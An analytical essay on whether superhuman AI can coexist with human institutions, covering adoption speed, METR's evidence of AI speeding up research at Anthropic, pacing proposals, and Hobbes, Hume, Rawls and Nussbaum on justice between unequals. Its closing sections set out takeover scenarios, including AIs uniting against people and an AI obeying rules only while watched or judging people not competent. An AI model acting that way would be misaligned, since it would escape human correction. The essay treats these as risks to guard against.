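Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence itself. They say that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with a joke from a 2017 paper. In *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used the same kind of objection to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person.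 They asked, for example, how anyone could define size when a snake might be forty feet long and six inches wide. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but both were clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

This is a good reply to the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless. A jumbo jet is longer, heavier and bulkier than a person, so it is bigger whichever measure we choose. Similarly, if an AI beat every person and organisation at almost everything, it wouldn't matter how we defined intelligence. But present AI is more like the snake, because the result depends on the measure. The agents that help with mathematics still fail most of OpenAI's complex coding tasks. The idea of superintelligence is coherent, but it doesn't describe any existing system.

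The joke also applies to people who use AI. A train with a person standing on top is, in a sense, larger than the train alone, but only by a couple of metres. The AI Futures Project thinks that a person using a very advanced AI would likewise be more intelligent in principle than the AI alone, but by an amount hardly worth mentioning. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a train driver matters because they decide when the train stops, even though they add almost nothing to its length. That answer works if the driver can in fact stop the train, which returns to their distinction between capability and power.

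The two sides also disagree about where the limits of forecasting are. The AI Futures Project agrees that chance limits forecasting, but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, because there is no single human level. The best forecaster in a village will probably lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. The best forecasters by 2010 were individual superforecasters, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters, though an observer in 1980 might have thought no one could do better than professional pundits.

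A series of broken records shows that earlier estimates of the limit were wrong, but not how much room for improvement remains. New champions kept breaking the men's 100-metre record, but it fell only from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009, an improvement of less than 4%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepted that forecasting has some limit but thought it might be close to today's best or "light-years beyond it".

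The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but says there is probably more room for improvement in fields such as energy generation. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because an AI no better than people at predicting elections could still gain an enormous advantage by designing better power plants, medicines or weapons. Even if both predictions hold forever, they cover only two of the abilities that confer power.

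### How the gaps compare with differences among people

The coexistence argument can hold even if AI is more capable than the best people, provided the gap stays within the wide range of differences that liberal institutions already handle. A typical adult couldn't follow a research paper in mathematics, yet mathematicians don't rule over everyone else.

In forecasting, AI is well within the human range. On the spring leaderboard, the best professional averaged 25.3 points per question, the best bot 20.5 and the weakest professional 18.6. The range is even wider among the general public. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that in October 2025, the language model GPT-4.5 forecast better than the median member of the public on ForecastBench, but worse than the superforecasters.

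On the hard medical cases, by contrast, MAI-DxO was 47 percentage points ahead of the physicians. The physicians were right in only 36% of cases, so they could be at most 36 points ahead of a person with no medical training, which is less than the system's lead over them. On the emergency cases, the AI's lead over doctors was 33 points, while doctors could be up to 47 points ahead of an untrained person. Percentage points are a crude measure, since going from 36% to 83% may be harder or easier than going from 0% to 36%.

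Patients already rely on doctors who know far more than they do. They rarely check a diagnosis themselves, but they can ask another doctor for a second opinion, and if something goes badly wrong, a court can consult several. This works because doctors are roughly as good as one another, even though they are much better than their patients. If the best AI systems become much better than every doctor, a useful second opinion will have to come from another AI. The patient would then depend on at least one of the two being honest, and on the two not making the same mistakes.

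## Whether change will be slow enough for institutions to adapt

A second opinion helps only if it comes before the operation. Error correction, one of the six mechanisms of coexistence, has the same limit. Voters, courts and regulators can put a mistake right only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to repair < time until the harm is permanent

People who expect AI to spread slowly think institutions will have enough time to adapt. Their critics expect AI to shorten the time available, while institutions still need about as long as before.

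### How long the law took before

Steamboats, cars and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans) all spread long before effective laws arrived. For CFCs, the table uses the date of the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. The other laws in the table are American.

| | Steamboats | Cars | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical version | 1807 | 1886 | 1928 |
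| Wide use | 1830s | 1920s | 1950s |
| First clear sign of serious harm | 1816 | 1899 | 1974 |
| Effective law | 1852 | 1966 | 1987 |

People noticed the harm from steamboats and cars at once. A boiler explosion killed passengers and crew on the Ohio River in 1816, and a taxi killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899. But Congress took 36 years to agree on what to do about steamboats and 67 years to agree on what to do about cars, and by then, in 1966, more than a million Americans had died on the roads.

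By contrast, nobody knew for 46 years that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed on a treaty only 13 years after the first warning. Even so, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

Institutions can also adapt quickly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% within minutes and then mostly recovered, an episode known as the Flash Crash. Automated trading probably played a part. By 10 June, regulators had approved circuit breakers that would pause trading in individual shares. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these circuit breakers as a model for regulating AI. But this was an easy case because everyone saw the fall, a regulator already had authority over the exchanges, and most of the damage reversed on its own.

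How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology spreads in the meantime. If its use doubles every d years and the law takes L years, use grows by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d)

If regulators respond ten years after a problem appears, and use of the technology doubles every five years, they face four times as much use as when the problem appeared. If use doubles every year, they face about a thousand times as much.

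### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares AI with electricity, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. One reason to expect a similar delay with AI is that employees don't write down much of what they know. A wholesaler's staff may know which customer always pays late but always pays. An AI system can't learn that from a manual, and what it learns at one wholesaler may be useless at the next.

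Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headlines about adoption. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most of those adults used it rarely. The study estimated that AI was used in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI made the hours in which it was used about 25% more productive, which is a respectable gain, but those hours were few. Early PCs also cost much more than a chatbot, so buying one showed more commitment.

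AI has improved enormously since 2024, but US productivity growth still looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, close to the average since the Second World War. That fits slow diffusion well, but it is weak evidence about the next decade, because American productivity figures in 1900 were a poor guide to the coming effects of electricity.

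Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, thinks the pattern of AI adoption so far is "totally normal, and boring even". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in November, he describes adoption as a social process in which people share information and learn. A few enthusiasts show what a tool can do, and others try it and keep it if it works for them. Most people wait until it is cheap and its use is obvious. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more. Vinsel also says we already know that AI is useful for historical research.

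Vinsel admits that his model leaves out workers whose bosses make them use AI. In those cases, he says, the managers are the real adopters. This is a large exception, because one manager's decision can change the work of ten thousand people who would each have taken years to decide for themselves.

### The boldest adopters

Vinsel has little interest in Silicon Valley's elites and would rather study ordinary organisations and everyday life. The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary organisations are the wrong ones to study, because the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast change comes. It believes Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals.

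The AI Futures Project's first example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" on X in July 2025 after an update that, according to the project, nobody had tested. The company briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it to check facts. The project also argues that AI spreads even where institutions are cautious, because anyone who can give an assistant instructions can use it. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot over lunch. In one survey the project cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

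These surveys have the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about, because they count a doctor who asked one question the same as one who asks fifty a day. But even light informal use makes errors harder to correct. Researchers could discover the failings of Epic's sepsis tool because hospitals had installed it and kept records, whereas nobody keeps a record of patients whose doctors took bad advice from a chatbot without telling anyone.

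The AI Futures Project also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in 2025, several media outlets noticed that the odd formula behind them matched what four popular AI models suggested. The government denied using AI. If an official had used it, a five-minute session could have affected most of the world's trade.

The groups that matter most in the AI Futures Project's forecast are AI companies, governments and armies. The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. The evidence of military use is thin, and the project says it doesn't know what the department is using AI for. Armies can take years to start using equipment they have already bought.

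Much of this disagreement is about which adopters to measure. Wages and living standards depend on the average firm, and there is good evidence that the average firm adopts new technology slowly. The balance of power depends more on the fastest adopters. If ninety-nine armies take twenty years to adopt a decisive weapon and one takes two, the average is nearly twenty years, but the ninety-nine are in danger by the third year.

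The AI Futures Project responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the cars took so long because they needed so much data, and that future systems may need less. This is a good point about driving, although teenagers have had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. It is less convincing about medicines, where the delay comes from waiting for patients' bodies to respond.

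### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies have the fewest obstacles to adopting AI. They know the technology, face little regulation and can use a new model before anyone else. The best outside evidence on them comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

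METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR ruled out growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, as the explanation. It also found no bottleneck likely to stop the trend within a year, although AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

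The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

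METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as people or AI to think of them. One model of this is

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI, and compute is what the company spends on experiments rather than on training the final model. If both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. A company whose researchers suddenly have twice as many ideas will want to buy more computers to test them, and some of the speedup then comes from the computers. This lowers the estimate of what AI does alone, but the company still moves faster.

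Other evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar gaps. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that AI more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion. People's own impressions are unreliable too. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but METR's own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, reported the smallest gains in value. A controlled trial would be better, but METR (2026) struggled to run one because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

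Capabilities also seem to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of this in three of the four measures it examined. Pretraining loss, a newer measure, shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so progress on other kinds of text may differ.

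In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's data with his company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic may still fall under the law because of a larger model, but the threshold was already a poor guide to capability within the law's first year.

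In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI speeds up research, its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to act. They also expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

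Faster research could also make problems harder to notice. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research, but the threshold is not much help if it is unclear whether models have crossed it, even when the risk turns out to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

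### A worked case: months to find, years to replace

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and were always there. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the work took.

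Replacing the affected systems will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to newer cryptography over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They have money, expert staff and advance knowledge of the problem. A water company or a county hospital lacks these advantages, and may not know which of its machines use the older cryptography.

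Institutions can take many years to respond to a known security weakness. In 2005, researchers published an attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. The main web browsers stopped trusting it for websites in 2017. The US standards agency, NIST, has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

Secrets make the problem worse, because an attacker can copy an encrypted message today and read it whenever a method becomes available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule. Data are at risk if

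x + y > z

where x is how long they must stay secret, y is how long it takes to switch to safe cryptography, and z is how long until an attacker can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for 30 years and needs 5 years to switch. It is safe only if the old cryptography holds for 35. If a discovery cuts z to 10, the hospital can't protect all its patients even by switching overnight, since someone may already have copied the files. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

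Even so, institutions did several things well. NIST had begun looking for replacements for existing encryption methods in 2016 because it feared that quantum computers would one day break them, and it published the first new standards in 2024. Those standards rest on different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. The two companies tested their models before release, told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their switch ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In a separate statement, quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the government found no "immediate and widespread threat".

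This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, and it worked against a threat that nobody had designed it for. But the defenders had a ten-year head start, because worries about quantum computers had led a committee to begin standardising a replacement in 2016. For most things AI might break, no comparable work has been under way.

The case is harder to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment, since both companies made their discoveries with models they had not released. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that nobody is harmed until an attacker uses such a weakness. But regulators can't inspect an attacker's deployment, so the useful chances to act came earlier, inside the two companies. Either company might have sold its discovery or kept quiet about it. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could do so too, and Anthropic and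 OpenAI themselves note that other countries also have AI laboratories.

### Slowing AI to the speed of institutions

If institutions can't speed up enough, governments and companies could slow AI down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but wants outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

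The effect of such a wait depends on how fast companies are moving. If a new generation takes T days to build and the company then waits w days, the number of generations a year is at most

365 ÷ (T + w)

assuming that the company gets nothing useful done while it waits. When T is 180, a 90-day wait lowers the number from about 2 to 1.4. If AI cuts T to 30, the same wait lowers it from about 12 to 3. So the rule would slow today's research moderately and put a firm ceiling on the runaway kind. However short T became, a company could never build more than about four generations a year.

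A ninety-day wait would give evaluators time to test a model and a company time to fix some of what they find, but most legislatures need longer to pass a law. Anthropic and OpenAI may need more than twice that long to replace their own cryptography. The wait would therefore allow time to notice problems and some time to agree on a response, but very little time to fix them.

A pacing rule also needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

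Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Tadepalli's analysis also favours this kind of rule. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel such work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would rather the definition be too broad than too narrow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures for public scrutiny: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. Because a company reporting on itself has an interest in how these figures look, Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

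Critics often object that pacing protects the companies already in the lead. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written in its own favour. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is a reason for suspicion. The objection is strongest against requirements with a fixed cost. If assessments and resident evaluators cost 50 million dollars a year, a company with 20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of it on them, and one with 500 million spends 10%.

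The 90-day waiting period, by contrast, would set a leader back 90 days against a close rival whose models aren't yet strong enough to trigger the rule. It would be odd for a leader to want this if its only aim were to stay ahead. The leader would lose even more ground to a rival in a country that hadn't signed up, which is presumably why the July letter asked for an international effort. Governments could make the fixed costs less unfair by paying for the evaluations themselves or exempting small developers. But if algorithms keep improving as fast as Kaplan describes, an exemption based on training compute would soon let powerful models through.

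## Whether peace among unequals depends on rough equality of strength

Slowing AI down would give people more time to write rules, but the rules would protect them only if the strongest party had some reason to obey. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether anyone owes justice to those too weak to help or hurt them. If justice depends on rough equality of strength, peace among today's unequal citizens may be little evidence of how people would fare beside a much stronger party.

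### Justice as a bargain

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought people were nearly equal in their ability to kill one another. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Even a champion wrestler can be killed in his sleep or overpowered by twenty neighbours.

Hobbes thought rough equality of strength led to conflict. Since anyone has some hope of beating anyone else, two people who want the same field become enemies. Each has reason to strike first, and to keep subduing others until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". Hobbes's solution is for everyone to accept a common power that they all fear. Even the strongest person needs this agreement, because rough equality leaves him unsafe on his own.

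In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes says that a man of "Power Irresistible" wouldn't have needed it, because he could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining God's authority, which he derived from God's omnipotence and not from his having created people. He didn't expect anyone on earth to have such power.

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that people respect property because doing so is useful. He tested this by changing the circumstances. Where land is plentiful and water scarce, people may own wells but not fields. After a shipwreck, survivors may take whatever keeps them alive. Hume then imagined creatures living among us, rational but too weak ever to make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They would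 own nothing securely, because "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

People who fear superhuman AI expect to be in the position of those creatures. Abundance might make that position less dangerous, since property, as Hume remarked, matters less when there is plenty for everyone. AI could make many goods plentiful, but whether there is enough depends on what the parties want. Ten billion people can eat only so much, whereas an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never have enough metal.

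In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) adopted much of Hume's account. He held that questions of justice arise when people make conflicting claims on moderately scarce goods. Without those conditions, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage in a world without danger. Nussbaum (2004) points out in *Beyond the Social Contract* that Rawls also kept Hume's condition that the parties be roughly equal, so that none can dominate the rest.

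Yet Rawls denied that the stronger party deserves better terms, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He discussed an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which two musicians, Matthew and Luke, have to divide up their playing time. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing at once. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objected that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same method would let him play as often as he liked.

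Rawls's remedy is the veil of ignorance. He asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their class, talents or strength. Someone who didn't know whether he was Matthew or Luke would hardly agree to let the drummer play every night. So for him, bargaining power doesn't affect the terms, but rough equality of strength still helps determine who takes part in choosing them.

### Rights without bargaining power

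In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum (2006) discusses three groups that she thinks contract theories fail: animals, people with disabilities and people in other countries. In the lectures behind the book, she describes Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha loves music and pretty dresses and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and she will always need others to wash and feed her.

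If justice is a bargain for mutual gain, it is hard to see why the others would include someone who cannot cooperate fully. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Nussbaum quotes, accepts this and writes that such people are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". Rawls would first design society's basic institutions for people who can cooperate fully throughout their lives, and leave the care of others to later legislation. Nussbaum objects that this treats their care as charity when it should be a matter of justice.

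Defenders of the contract could say that disabled people do contribute when others let them. Someone in a wheelchair can't reach an office up a flight of stairs but can work well in one with a ramp. Nussbaum agrees but thinks the theory still fails, because rebuilding every office and bus for a rare disability may cost more than it brings in, and some people will never be able to work. A theory that bases rights on usefulness has to leave these people out.

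Nussbaum traces the problem to a confusion between who frames the principles and whom they are framed for. Only people who can reason and negotiate can draw up rules, but the rules can still protect a baby. In her own theory, the capabilities approach, she judges a society by "what people are actually able to do and to be" (quoted from the book in Fenton 2007, *Human Flourishing and Human Capability*). On this approach, people have claims to things like health and education whether or not they can offer anything in return. Nussbaum extends it to animals, which she thinks have a moral right to decent treatment.

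This is a convincing account of what the strong owe the weak. But the coexistence argument depends on a prediction about what the strong will do, and they can ignore their obligations. Nussbaum offers part of that prediction when she says that people's idea of their own good includes the good of vulnerable others. That is a claim about human beings, and we can test it on cases where one side was much weaker than the other.

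### Whom the strong have spared

Four things might have protected the weak in such cases: sympathy, allies among the strong, the strong side's expectation of becoming weak itself, and their own usefulness to the strong. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| | Sympathy | Allies among the strong | Expectation of becoming weak | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori in the 1860s | Some | Few | None | Little, since settlers wanted the land |
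| Farm animals | Some | Campaigners | None | Makes them numerous but gets them killed |
| Children | Strong | Parents and other adults | None | Mostly in the future |
| People with severe disabilities | Strong in families | Relatives, lawyers, clergy | Some | Often little |
| The old | Strong in families | Their children | Strong | Mostly in the past |
| Small states | Little | Rival powers | Little | Sometimes, as bases or suppliers |

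New Zealand is an especially clear colonial case because the balance of strength there changed within twenty years. In 1840, the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs and promised Māori possession of their lands. The country then had about 80,000 Māori, many with muskets, and only about 2,000 Europeans. In Australia, where Aboriginal peoples mostly had no guns, the Crown never signed a treaty. The comparison isn't perfect, since campaigners for indigenous peoples had gained influence in London by 1840.

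By 1858 the settlers outnumbered Māori. In 1863, with a war under way, New Zealand's parliament passed a law under which more than a million hectares were confiscated, including land belonging to Māori who hadn't fought against the government. In 1877 the chief justice called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity".

This is awkward for the coexistence argument, because New Zealand had an elected parliament and working courts, which kept the peace among the settlers well enough. But few Māori could vote, since voters had to hold property individually and Māori owned most of their land in common. Hume had written a century earlier that Europeans, because of their superiority over American Indians, had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

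Hume thought people stood in the same relation to animals as to his imaginary weak creatures. Nussbaum adds that we don't need a bargain with dangerous animals because we can just kill them. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, which farmers breed in such numbers and kill after a few weeks because they are useful. Sympathy has still led to some protection for animals. A European Union ban on the barest battery cages took full effect in 2012, although hens had no way to press for it. Nussbaum is right that people sometimes restrain themselves without any pressure from the weak, but this ban only limits how farmers keep hens and still allows farmers to kill them.

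Children do far better, although no adult expects to become a child again and a baby produces nothing for years. Most parents love their children, and other adults can step in when parents fail. In 1874, a charity worker in New York tried to help Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl of about ten whose foster mother beat her, but couldn't get the authorities to act. The charity worker turned to the head of the city's society for the prevention of cruelty to animals, whose lawyer took the case to court. New York had no society for the prevention of cruelty to children until after that case.

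The history of people with severe disabilities shows how much allies matter when a government turns against its own citizens. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi government killed about 70,000 institutionalized patients in gas chambers. Relatives complained, and Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from the pulpit. Hitler then stopped the gassings, although hospital staff went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and overdose. The patients had no power to resist, and they owed this late and partial protection to people whose cooperation the government wanted in wartime. Allies can do much more under a government that obeys courts. In 1972, lawyers for a group of disabled children persuaded a federal court that public schools in Washington, D.C., couldn't use cost as a reason to exclude them.

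Anyone can become disabled through an accident, which gives even selfish people a reason to support help for disabled people. Nussbaum notes that the legal scholar Richard Epstein takes this reason seriously, although he opposes laws protecting disabled people's rights. She replies that there is no sharp line between temporary and lifelong disabilities, so covering only the temporary ones would be arbitrary. A purely selfish person might still exclude lifelong disabilities, since she can no longer be born disabled.

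The old benefit most from this motive, because nearly every worker hopes to live long enough to join them. We can write the condition for a purely selfish party to spare the weak as

p × s × B > c

where p is the chance that it will one day be weak itself, B is what mistreatment would then cost it, and c is what it costs to spare the weak now. The term s is how much its behaviour now changes the chance that others will mistreat it later. Take a worker of forty who has an 80% chance of reaching old age and would lose 200,000 euros if there were no pensions by then. If abolishing pensions today would raise the chance of that by 50 percentage points, keeping them is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 200,000 = 80,000 euros to her.

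Barnett's suggestion that AIs may fear their more capable successors makes p high for an AI. But s could be tiny, because the successors might see no connection between how older AIs treated people and how they should treat older AIs. If p is 90% and s is 0.1%, the same loss justifies a cost of only 180 euros. Assadi's argument from precedent works only if s is large. Hanson's comparison of future people with retirees has a similar weakness, since it relies on the security of a group that nearly everyone expects to join. Gauthier gives another reason to care for the old: they have already earned it through earlier work. People could say that they had earned care too, by building AI, but this would only sway an AI that cared about returning favours.

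Sympathy plays a smaller part between states. From the 1950s to the 1970s, Iceland, which has no army, repeatedly extended its fishing limits, and its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers. Britain sent warships but gave way in 1976. Iceland had threatened to close a NATO base that the United States used to watch Soviet submarines, so Britain's allies wanted the dispute over. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had no such leverage in 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided the region into spheres of influence. The Soviet Union annexed all three the next year. A small state can do well while the powers around it are rivals, but it may be in danger once they reach an agreement.

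Hume noticed that ties between a stronger group and a weaker one can keep the stronger from uniting against the weaker. He thought men together had the strength to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women were "commonly able to break the confederacy" through their influence on individual men. All-male parliaments did eventually give women the vote, though it took long campaigns, and women were half the population and did much of its work. AIs with close ties to particular people might likewise refuse to join other AIs against them, but this would help only if the friendly AIs were strong enough to affect the outcome.

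### Stronger than any one person, or stronger than everyone

A violent father is much stronger than his child, but he is weaker than the neighbours and the police. In many of the successful cases, too, the weak party couldn't restrain the strong one, but others could.

If S is the strength of the strongest party, T the combined strength of everyone else, and f the share of T that people can bring together against it, they can restrain it when

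f × T > S

The gaps among citizens can be enormous without coming close to this limit. A billionaire with $200 billion has a million times as much as a household with $200,000. But American households together own more than $160 trillion, so the others could match him by pooling about one part in 800 of that. He also keeps his fortune only as long as banks, courts and tenants treat it as his.

The state is a harder case, because it can defeat any citizen and most groups of them. Even so, it depends on people who can refuse to act. Hume wrote in 1741 that since force is always on the side of the governed, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. It had enough armed men nearby to stop them, but the order to attack never came, and the government fell within weeks. A state that used machines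 as soldiers and officials would not depend on people's willingness to serve in those roles.

If S is larger than T, people can't restrain the strongest party even if they all act together, because f can't be more than 1. Superhuman AI might never reach that point, and several rival AIs could check one another, which would put people in roughly Iceland's position. But if one system, or a group of systems acting together, did become stronger than everyone else, we could infer little from the peace among citizens about how it would treat us.

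To see why, suppose Anna thinks liberal institutions can keep the peace however unequal the parties are. Ben thinks they can do so only while nobody is able to defeat everyone else. A piece of evidence should move us towards Anna's view only if the ratio

P(evidence | Anna is right) ÷ P(evidence | Ben is right)

is greater than 1. Both of them expect a billionaire and a bus driver to live in peace under the same courts. If each view gives that a 95% chance, the ratio is exactly 1, and adding another century of such peace doesn't change it. The peace does count against a cruder view, that people prey on anyone weaker than themselves. It also shows that liberal institutions can manage very large differences in wealth and skill, which matters for AI systems that remain weaker than the rest of society.

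To decide between Anna and Ben, we need cases in which the weak side had little hope of outside help. New Zealand in the 1860s favours Ben, and so does most of the history of farm animals. The ban on battery cages gives Anna a little support. None of these cases is very close to superhuman AI. Nussbaum thinks people's power over other species exceeds any power that one person or nation has held over other people, so the colonial cases may understate the gap between people and superhuman AI. The animal cases are closer in that respect, but animals could never explain what they wanted or offer a deal. People could do both, which would help them if the AI were willing to listen.

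### Norms that outlast the balance of power

Defenders of coexistence can reply that the strong may keep following a rule after they no longer have to. Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, and elected governments have since had the power to take the dukes' estates. These governments taxed inheritances heavily, but the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair. Voters had grown up believing that a person's land is his own, and many of them owned a house or hoped to.

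If AIs came to respect people's rights while people could still correct them, they might continue to do so after becoming stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares's city governed by mice would look more stable if the human residents sincerely believed they ought to obey the mice. This reply doesn't require AIs to fear people or gain anything from them, though it does depend on several other assumptions.

The AIs would have to accept the rule, not just follow it while people were watching. They would also have to keep counting people among those it protects. The settlers in New Zealand respected property all along but decided that much of the Māori's land was no longer protected. An AI could similarly believe that every competent agent has rights but conclude, after comparing people with itself, that people weren't competent.

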